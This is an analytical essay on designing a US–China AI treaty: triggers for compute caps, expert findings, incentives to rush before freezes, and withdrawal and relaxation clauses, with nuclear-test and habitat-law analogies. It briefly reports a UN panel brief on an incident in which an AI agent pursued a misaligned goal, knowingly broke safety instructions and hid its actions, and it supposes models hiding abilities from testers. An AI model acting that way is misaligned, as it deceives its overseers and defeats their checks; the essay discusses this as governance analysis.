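The AI Futures Project describes a hypothetical dispute in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring skills while it works. The economic value could be huge, but safety checks at that time examine a model before its release, so they would miss anything it learned later. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the US president and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that also binds the United States. More generally, the AI Futures Project expects countries to ban practices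 that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

In July 2026, the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that Plan A was a deal without decision procedures, and asked whether the plan was instead to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The essay argues that an agreement should leave less to raw power than there was before, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is meant to do. Under what Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction, each country could destroy much of the other's computing capacity if it was willing to lose its own. Governments would want to know what steps came between a complaint and that destruction.

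The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight. A procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

In a later exchange, the critic compared the plan with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. For AI, the critic said, the signal would be more like a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, concluding that someone might have launched. Leaders would then suspect their rival might use the threat for other purposes. China, for instance, might destroy everyone's computing capacity if its own economy depended less on computing.

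The comparison is fair, although missile warnings can be wrong too. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. Ground radar could check such a report within minutes, but nothing could settle an argument about continual learning that quickly.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to include and still preferred its choice. He said he would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one that worked. Until then, he argued, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present, even if countries had to improvise case by case.

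Kokotajlo and the critic are partly answering different questions. Kokotajlo compares a world with the deal to one without it, and on that question he has a good case. Today Beijing might never hear of a risky training method inside an American company, but in his example both presidents know what they are arguing about. The critic asks whether the presidents would sign the deal at all. A leader who signed would be accepting a definite danger, a rival's power over the national economy, to avoid one that still seems vague.

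Plan A could answer part of the objection without setting up a court. The deal might require a company to suspend a disputed practice for 60 days while the governments talk. The Chinese company could not then finish its work before the presidents had spoken, although the suspension would not settle who was right.

### Requiring both states or only one

Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off between requiring consensus and letting either state declare that a trigger has fired. Suppose experts from state A and state B examine the evidence separately. Each group recognises a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger.

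- If both groups must agree, the treaty catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of real dangers and reacts to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless cases.
- If either group is enough, it catches 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% of real dangers and reacts to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of harmless cases.

Which rule is better depends on how common real dangers are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If 100 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, requiring both groups to agree catches 64 dangers and produces nine false alarms, while accepting either group's finding catches 96 and produces 171. The looser rule produces about five extra false alarms for each extra danger it catches. A and B might accept that many false alarms if the result was a meeting or a 30-day pause, as in the incident clause, where either state can call for talks. They would be less likely to accept them if the result was a permanent cap.

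Adding a third state, C, could help. If its experts were equally good and two of the three states had to agree, they would catch 90% of dangers and react to only 3% of harmless cases. This would be politically difficult, because A and C could then impose a cap on B. If new members received vetoes instead, the states would act much more slowly. Five states that all had to agree would catch only 33% of dangers, which supports Scher and colleagues' preference for a small Council.

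These figures assume the groups judge independently, but experts read the same papers and use similar tests. A model that hid its abilities from A's testers would probably fool B's as well. The next table shows how the results change as the two groups' judgements become more alike. A correlation of 0 means the groups' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the groups always agree.

| Rule and result | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
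|---|---|---|---|
| Both required: real dangers caught | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Both required: false alarms | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Either enough: real dangers caught | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Either enough: false alarms | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the choice of rule matters less and a second opinion adds less information. But if each side's experts know their own country's models well and fear the other's, they may disagree more often than chance would predict.

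Governments may also misreport what their experts find. If A is ahead and admits only half of the dangers its experts recognise, the rule that requires both governments to agree catches 32% of real dangers. A might do this to protect its lead, but also to avoid revealing an intelligence source or telling B what its best model can do. B could not tell a false denial from an honest disagreement, and the veto over the readiness of verification tools has a similar problem.

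Accepting either state's word protects the treaty against denial, since B can still declare a danger that A denies. If A denies half of the dangers its experts see, this rule would catch 88% of dangers. It also encourages exaggeration. If B is behind and declares a danger in 40% of harmless cases, the trigger fires in 46% of them.

A and B could make both kinds of dishonesty harder by having their scientists seal their verdicts before either government comments, using the cryptographic escrow that Harack and colleagues describe. When the verdicts were opened, each side would see whether the other's government had overruled its scientists. This would work only if the scientists could record an unwelcome verdict without losing their jobs.

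### Could scientists supply a shared finding?

A body that neither government controls might produce a finding that both could use. The obvious candidate is the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts from all regions that the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, assessed the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI agent had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to.

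The panel took both main explanations of the incident seriously. It called neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation, but was more concerned by the other explanation, that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would remain controllable.

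The panel's brief is careful and useful science, but it would be hard to apply as a trigger because a treaty needs a yes-or-no answer, which the panel was not asked to give. The brief also came two months after OpenAI's admission, while the incident clause between A and B allows fourteen days. In its preliminary report in July, the panel itself warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A panel with the power to start a new phase would therefore have to rule on weaker evidence than scientists usually want.

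The UN panel's authority would also be open to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a tension between governments, which want advice that takes account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. That would matter for a trigger, because a finding that "an AI agent" caused harm does not establish which company or state must answer for it.

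The United States is unlikely to let a UN body make such a decision soon, since Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in the same month as the brief. A more modest role seems possible, in which a finding by the panel could oblige A and B to meet within two weeks and explain publicly why they accept or reject it. The two states would still decide, but ignoring the evidence would be more embarrassing.

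Joint testing would involve the two governments more directly. American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on the same model, so neither side would have to rely on the other's reports. The obstacle is partly bureaucratic. Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security, so the people who could judge the model might be unable to commit their government.

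They could begin with open models, such as the Chinese GLM-5.2, which testers in both countries can already download, so neither side would have to give up a secret. If the teams first worked separately, they would also learn how often they agreed, and those measured rates would replace the invented 80% and 10%. The results would be less reassuring for secret frontier models, where each government has more to hide.

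Plan A's open research would go much further. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author works at METR, says outsiders could see almost everything a company's researchers see and run the same experiments. METR now has to justify each piece of information it wants to publish, and companies can redact what they share. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence for its report on frontier risks. When other experts saw more of it, they raised many new points. With open research, that discussion could start on the first day and include Chinese scientists.

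The newsletter acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. It expects a more limited system of outside audits instead.

Governments might agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to an international consortium that exposed their research, constrained their military and weakened the Party's control. A treaty can reduce this problem by fixing the obligation in advance, so that a finding puts the cap into effect without another negotiation. But governments then have more reason to dispute the finding, because they know what restrictions will follow.

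### The four triggers compared

The four kinds of trigger differ greatly in how much someone has to decide. The ratings below apply to rival states that can inspect declared sites but do not trust each other's reports.

| Trigger | Visibility to rivals | Room for dispute | Room for manipulation | Closeness to the actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | High: both states use the same calendar | Low: they can argue only about postponing it or about what is due | Low for the date itself, though states can act early to get ahead of it | Low: negotiators choose it years before they know what AI can do |
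| Compute or capability threshold | Medium for compute, because inspectors can count chips at known sites; low for capability, because the developer holds the model | Medium for compute, because of how to count it; high for capability, because many tests are inconclusive | Medium for compute, through hidden chips; high for capability, through weak tests or deliberately poor results | Medium for compute, and falling as algorithms improve; high for capability if the tests work |
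| Verification readiness | Medium: both states can watch a trial, but each may know secret ways to defeat the tools | High: engineers can always find another flaw | High: a state can starve the research of money or refuse to certify the tools | Low: it depends on what inspectors can check, not on what AI can do |
| Crisis | High for a public disaster; low for a failure inside a company or a secret project | High: states can dispute the cause and what it means for the future | Medium: a disaster is risky to stage, but an incident is easy to hide or exaggerate | Medium: the harm is real, but it may come too late, and the most dangerous systems may give no warning |

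## How triggers reward rushing and lock in early leads

Neither A nor B can make a fixed date arrive sooner, but both can act before it does. If they know in advance that a cap on chips is coming, they have time to buy more first. They benefit from this only if the treaty has grandfathering, meaning that the parties keep what they had before the rule took effect. Advance notice and grandfathering together lead to a rush to the threshold, in which parties speed up an activity to get past a line before a rule applies.

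### A freeze announced a year ahead

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 A and B announce a freeze. From 1 January 2029, neither may own more AI chips than it has on that day, though each may replace chips that wear out. At the announcement, A has ten million H100-equivalents and B has two million.

Even without a rush, growth at the current rate would greatly widen the gap between A and B. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 10% a month, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, A would enter the freeze with 33 million chips and B with 6.6 million, and the gap between them would grow from 8 million to more than 26 million.

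Each state can also buy a million chips on top of its normal purchases, for about $31 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Suppose these rushed purchases earn back only $11 billion, so the net cost is $20 billion. Suppose also that each government values a lasting gain of a million chips over its rival at $50 billion, and an equal loss at minus $50 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

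| | B buys no extra chips | B buys a million extra |
|---|---|---|
| A buys no extra chips | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −50, B: +30 |
| A buys a million extra | A: +30, B: −50 | A: −20, B: −20 |

A does better by buying, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains $30 billion instead of nothing, and if B buys, A loses $20 billion instead of $50 billion. The same is true for B, so both buy. Each ends up $20 billion poorer with the gap between them unchanged, and the world has two million more chips than if both had held back.

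Buying extra chips is no longer the best move if the lasting advantage is worth less than their net cost. The $50 billion advantage might be spread over five years, at $10 billion a year. If both governments expected the freeze to collapse within two years, the advantage would be worth less than the chips' net cost. The more durable a treaty looks, therefore, the more reason states have to rush.

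Now suppose the freeze sets each state's limit at its holdings on 31 December 2027, the day before the announcement. An extra million chips no longer raises the buyer's limit, and the buyer must give them up a year later. The $50 billion gain disappears while the cost remains, so neither state buys.

This works only if the date comes as a surprise. If chip buyers heard about the talks in the summer of 2027, they would rush to buy then. Inspectors would also have to establish what each state owned on a past date. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather intelligence on each other's clusters before an agreement, and to collect several years of sales records from chip makers. Both would help inspectors work out what each state owned.

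A real rush would also run into shortages. If factories were already selling every chip they could make, extra orders would mainly raise prices and move chips from one buyer to another, which would favour the richer state. Data centres also take time to build. Finke cites about four months for the fastest large one so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. Twelve months' notice is therefore enough to build a new site, while two months would mostly help states that had already started building. But if the freeze counted chips that a state owned, rather than chips in use, the state could store them in a warehouse without building a data centre.

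### Nuclear tests before two bans

Nuclear testing provides the clearest example of such a rush between rival states. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a ban, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The talks opened ten weeks later, on 31 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* is the source for the yearly figures.

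| Tests by | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 |
| Britain | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| All three | 33 | 55 | 116 | 0 |

American laboratories carried out 29 tests in October 1958, four of them on the last day. They cancelled another because bad weather had delayed it past the midnight deadline. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November before it joined the moratorium.

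The rush explains only part of the increase. The number of tests had been rising for years, and the hurried autumn series in Nevada accounted for 37 of the 77 American tests. Still, 29 tests in one month was nearly as many as the United States carried out in all of 1957.

The rush before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was much smaller. France had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight tests and promised to sign the ban, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide to France. The Independent reported the official explanation that engineers needed data to make their computer simulations match real explosions, and suggested that France also feared falling behind technically. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996, so only France clearly sped up. The United States, which already had results from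 more than 1,000 tests, did not test in those years.

French engineers could keep using their test data after the ban, much as a developer could keep using a model it trained before a cap. This part of the comparison applies well to AI. The comparison also suggests that the state with less to build on may have more reason to rush.

AI developers may not face the kind of public pressure that nuclear testing did. France stopped after six tests amid protests and a boycott of French goods, according to *Fifteenth anniversary*, an article by the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. Foreigners could easily detect those explosions but might not notice a training run inside a private data centre. AI developers are also already racing, so a deadline might speed them up less than it did the government laboratories of 1958.

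### The cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT's drafters left no time for a rush because they chose a cutoff date in the past. The treaty, as printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. According to the National Security Archive's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their draft treaty on 24 August 1967, nearly eight months after the cutoff.

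Five countries qualified. The last was China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and none of them became a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Setting the date in the past may have prevented only a small rush, since building a bomb takes years and few countries were close in 1967.

The cut-off removed the incentive to rush but still rewarded countries that had moved early. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, which India has long criticized for dividing the world into two classes. An AI agreement that set its baseline at a past date could meet the same objection from countries that had few chips on that date.

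The date would also be harder to apply to AI. Other countries can usually tell whether a state has exploded a nuclear bomb, and the answer is yes or no. A state's chip total changes every day, and outsiders have to estimate it.

### Landowners and woodpeckers

Economists have measured this kind of behaviour in North Carolina's forests. Under the American Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but they may cut down every tree before it arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and protecting one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales.

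In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether landowners cut their trees sooner when many woodpeckers lived nearby, which made restrictions more likely. They followed 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. The estimated chance that 50-year-old trees were harvested during this period was 44.1% with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger. The effect was statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within five.

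The three-year average may reflect a few large changes. Lueck and Michael point out that it would also result if just one owner in ten cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70. They estimate that early cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies, but they could not tell whether the law had protected more habitat than it led owners to destroy.

Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to the woodpeckers were quick to cut their timber. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found the same pattern in the 1980s but little sign of it in the 1990s. From 1995, the government promised landowners who protected their existing birds that it would not add restrictions when more arrived. The timing suggests the promise helped, though officials had also proposed halving the land required for each colony.

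Other cases range from a very large rush to none. In 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* found no real rush in the two months before the United States closed an area of the Atlantic to commercial fishing. The number of tuna boats there did rise, but it rose just as much outside the area because fishing was good that autumn.

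The woodpecker study has the best measurements, but its subject is the furthest from AI. It supports the prediction that some owners will act early when a rule exempts what they have already done. Its figures are a poor guide to how much A and B would rush, because forest owners faced an uncertain restriction and a modest loss, while two rival governments might believe their security was at stake.

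### Rushing under each kind of trigger

Under a date clause, A and B could stockpile finished models as well as chips. Suppose A completes a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP just before a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP takes effect. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, B would need about 2.1 years to match that model within the cap, because the computation must fall tenfold and 3 to the power of 2.1 is roughly ten. If the treaty also slowed research into algorithms, A's lead would last longer. A treaty that did more to slow AI would therefore increase the reward for a last large run, and developers rushing to finish it might cut back on safety tests.

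A series of dates creates several such opportunities, and Scher and colleagues admit that registering clusters in stages might give states more chances to hide chips. In their schedule, a cluster of 1,100 chips must be monitored by Day 10, but two clusters of 550 need not be monitored until Day 100. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid the rules, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to know that the two halves were once a single cluster.

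Developers can also stay just below a compute threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, a company might plan several runs of 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and put more effort into better algorithms. If the trigger is a capability test, the company might finish training and delay the test. The treaty could prevent this by requiring tests at fixed points during training.

When a cap has to wait for verification tools, a state can gain time to buy chips by working slowly on the tools. At the recent rate of growth, a six-month delay would raise A's holdings from 10 million to about 18 million and B's from 2 million to 3.6 million. A would gain more chips than B, though the ratio between their holdings would stay the same.

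A sudden crisis gives states the least time to prepare, because nobody knows when it will happen. But the fourteen days that A and B allow between a serious incident and their meeting could be enough for one more training run, since a million H100s need about 12 days for 10²⁷ FLOP. A state that did not want a cap could also hide an incident until its run had finished. A state that was behind might use its rival's public model to cause harm, then blame the rival. An immediate pause after any serious incident would prevent a last run, but it would make staging an incident more tempting.

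### Who gains from grandfathering

A freeze at present holdings would favour the United States, which has about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing capacity, while China has about 15%. These shares come from a chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Applied to Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, they come to about 12.8 million for the United States and 2.6 million for China.

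Epoch AI also found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. They averaged 14% each, which is nearly as much computing capacity as all of China had. Some of their data centres are abroad, so negotiators would have to decide whether to count a chip towards its owner's country or the country where it is located.

China could object that American policy helped to create the gap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes an earlier American framework that aimed to preserve the American lead by keeping advanced chips out of China entirely. Washington has since allowed some sales. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, says around ten Chinese companies received approval to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. That is at most about 750,000 chips, less than 5% of the world total. Under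 a freeze, China would accept by treaty a shortage that it now blames on the United States.

Whether China would still sign depends partly on how it expects to fare without a freeze. A critic of Plan A doubts that China expects to fall behind, since it leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. The AI Futures Project accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but argued that the United States would then have more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share of the world's computing capacity at 11%, measured by power use, and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. If Beijing believed that forecast, a freeze at present shares would leave it only about four percentage points below where it expected to be, but a freeze would look much worse if it expected to reach half the world's capacity.

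Countries that enter the field later would have even less reason to agree to a freeze. The European Union has under 5% of the capacity in MUFG's chart, and all countries outside the EU, the United States and China together have about 5%. A freeze would leave most governments dependent on foreign AI for as long as it lasted.

An equal limit on training would remove only part of the American advantage. The MIRI draft sets the same training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give up the American technological lead. But owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. If AI systems were doing much of the world's work, the United States could run about five times as many as China could.

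### Ways to remove the reward

Setting the baseline in the past is the most direct way to remove the reward for rushing, but the older the baseline, the harder it is to accept. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a state that kept buying normally would have acquired 70% of its chips within the past year. A baseline one year old would require it to give up all of those, including chips that companies had bought in good faith. A and B could soften this by allowing the newer chips to run finished models under inspection, but not to train new ones.

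They could also stop large training runs and chip purchases while they negotiate. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a similar "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests in 1954. When Eisenhower offered a test moratorium in 1958, ten weeks passed before the talks began, which left time for extra tests. A standstill that began on the day it was announced would have left almost no time for them.

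A standstill also relieves the leading state of pressure to settle, since its lead is safe as long as the talks continue. B might therefore want the standstill to expire after, for example, six months unless A had agreed to discuss a fairer share. But then a state that wanted to resume buying would only have to wait for the standstill to expire. The nuclear testing moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

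Limits on chip production would restrain buyers even if they could not trust each other's reports. Stanford HAI notes that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading AI chips. The MIRI draft would track new chips from the factory on and halt production wherever tracking was impossible. But it would not cap total production, so monitored factories could keep supplying a rush. A cap would prevent that, but it would also stop B from catching up, and B might then build factories in secret.

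Even a training limit low enough to catch existing models would leave a reward for a last-minute run, because the MIRI draft lets people go on running old models, including those far above the new limit. Scher and colleagues compare their low limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but that treaty listed by name the warships that each country had to scrap. If A had a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and B could train only up to 10²⁴, B would need more than six years of average algorithmic progress to match it, so the low limit would make A's old model more valuable. To remove the reward, the AI treaty would also have to ban the use of models completed after a chosen date, and even that would not work for models whose weights were already public.

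The naval treaty is also a warning about unequal limits. Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States and Britain, but in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave.

Catch-up rights address that resentment. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that Plan A would let many companies and countries come close to the frontier. Under a chip treaty, country A might stay at ten million chips while country B could grow from two million to five million, which would take about nine months at the recent rate of growth. B would then have a reason to sign and less reason to rush. But A would have to give up part of its lead, and the world would have more chips that could train dangerous systems if the treaty failed.

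The right could also discourage A from buying early. Suppose B may add one chip to its limit for every extra chip A buys during the notice period. A would then have spent $20 billion on its million extra chips without gaining a lasting advantage over B. This would work only if B could buy the matching chips, so A would have to relax its export controls.

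## Conditions for loosening the limits or leaving

How much A and B gain from a last-minute rush depends on how long the limits then last. Most proposals would eventually loosen them, since a permanent cap would also give up the benefits of better AI. Finke points out that researchers have written little about how this would happen, because they have concentrated on the limits themselves. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation. Some countries outside the treaty have a smaller but real capacity to build frontier AI, and no signatory can remotely shut down another's chips.

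### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests:

- *Accuracy*: the parties can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake are trying to meet it.
- *Verifiability*: every party can tell, from evidence it trusts, whether the condition holds.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a state whose view of AI changes still has a plausible way out.
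- *Precedent*: earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A less worried government would care more about its freedom to leave.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
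| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

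"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to withstand shocks such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. The global project would replace competing companies, so it could spend more on safety without fear of losing a race. But if the treaty loosened the limits only after a particular state joined the project, that state could keep them in place by staying out.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can always agree to end a treaty, even if it has no condition for relaxing its limits. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, one party can rarely leave alone, although a fundamental change that nobody foresaw may justify it. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but says one likely example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

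The grades are rough and not fully consistent. Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, while his table rates it as medium. A bigger problem is that he grades the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy, though he calls it weak evidence of safety, and its ranking depends heavily on that grade. If high, medium and low grades earn three, two and one points, and the four tests are weighted four, three, two and one in his order of importance, the absence of incidents comes second with 21 points, behind preparedness with 23 and ahead of four others with 17 to 19. With a low grade for accuracy, it would drop to joint last.

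### Five years to write the conditions

Preparedness has the highest accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it. Finke therefore recommends that the treaty impose limits for five years and set up a new organisation to write the conditions for relaxing them during that time. The conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic upheaval in society. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke does not say whether the original cap stays in force while the parties work to meet the agreed conditions, though that seems to be the intention.

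The model is the 1985 framework treaty on ozone, in which governments promised research and left binding limits for later. Ozone loss was slow enough for that order to work. AI moves much faster, so Finke reverses the order and sets limits from the first day, leaving the conditions for loosening them for later. He also expects the organisation to write better conditions once it has seen how the cap affects safety research.

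The parties must approve the organisation's proposals because some governments will want stricter conditions than others. If unanimous agreement looks unlikely, Finke would let a chosen group of signatories decide. He suggests researchers could start now by surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which dangers matter and which remedies look promising. He expects contradictory answers at first, but also some unexpected agreement.

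Finke acknowledges that a five-year limit has a drawback. If companies expect the treaty to lapse, they can spend its last year preparing for a burst of training when it ends, much like the rush before a freeze.

### Leaving at four months' notice

Finke would let a state leave after extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice. He bases the figure on how long data centres take to build. Suppose a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. At the pace of the fastest large data centre so far, construction would take about four months. A member state that already has data centres needs only to be released from the treaty. If it gives notice on the day construction starts, it can exceed the limit as soon as the other country's data centre could open.

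If A takes two months to detect C's project and gives notice then, A is free two months after C's site opens. With a 12-month notice period, A would not be free until ten months after the opening.

The four-month figure depends on the cap. Finke notes that construction would take less time if smaller sites became enough to break the limit. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in little more than a day, and C might fit those chips into an existing building. Four months would then be far too long for A's purposes. But inspectors who tracked chips well could anticipate C's purchases and give A more time.

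Notice also protects the states that stay. B would have only four months to decide how to respond to A's departure. That is fairly short, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

### Twelve months and no chips

The MIRI draft agreement has no end date, but a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, which leaves inspectors time to disarm it. During that year it must send its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it withdraws, it still faces sanctions or attack if it appears to be working towards superintelligence.

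Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the earlier withdrawal clauses they could readily find. They want high barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could lead others to leave and race too. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

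The surrender clause would probably work best against a small country that depends on imported chips. A great power that wanted to build superintelligence would gain nothing by giving notice and handing over the equipment it needed. It would do better to cheat in secret or expel the inspectors without warning. Scher and colleagues accept that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. Their clause gives a state almost no reason to leave honestly, and Finke warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the rules.

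### What earlier treaties provided

Finke supports his advice with the histories of earlier treaties, but some of his dates and periods do not match the record. The table gives the terms from the treaties themselves.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until two years after any party gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in December 1936 |
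| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many parties do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | No party has left |

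Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing the naval treaty, not at the end of a "24-year period" as Finke writes, and its notice took effect on the earliest date that Article XXIII allowed. This error affects his recommendation to leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI, which he bases partly on the naval treaty's "relative success". The treaty is poor evidence that states will stay when leaving is hard, because it ended at the first opportunity.

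He also gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three, so his four months is slightly longer than the NPT's period, not shorter. He makes a smaller mistake about New START, which the two governments extended two days before it would have expired, not a month before.

North Korea's case under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states can dispute even a plain notice clause. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it argued that it had only that one day left to serve. An AI treaty could prevent this dispute by stating that a country that suspends its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

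None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies a finding that would end it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he does not cover, came closer. It scheduled further sanctions relief for eight years after adoption, or for when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first. The United States left in 2018, before either had happened. A and B could copy this form, but the cap would then loosen on the set date even if AI had become more dangerous. It would be safer to loosen the cap at whichever comes later, the date or the finding.

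### Who could certify that AI is safe to build

Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the MIRI limits but leave the details open. The conditions include a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add remedies for unemployment or the concentration of power.

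Someone would have to decide what counts as a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. A and B might require the share to fall below 5%. But many people who understand frontier AI work for companies that would profit from a higher cap, and either government could choose whom to ask.

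The parties could instead appoint a council of experts, as Finke discusses, and ask it whether ending the limits would make a catastrophe in the next 25 years substantially more likely. This broad question is close to what governments want to know, but the council might care less about unemployment than one signatory and be more cautious than another. A signatory that disagreed with the council would feel that outsiders were deciding its policy. Alternatively, the council could judge solutions to a list of narrower problems that would provide a basis for safe development once solved, similar to the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Experts can judge a proof more easily than a forecast, but the people who choose the list may leave out the problem that turns out to matter.

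Developers would aim to meet the listed conditions as written. One of Finke's examples is an AI model above a set capability level whose every output researchers can explain through features they understand. A company could design a model to be easy to explain, pass with it, and then use the higher cap to train a completely different one. A better clause would require each later model to pass as well, although that would replace a one-time finding with a permanent licensing system.

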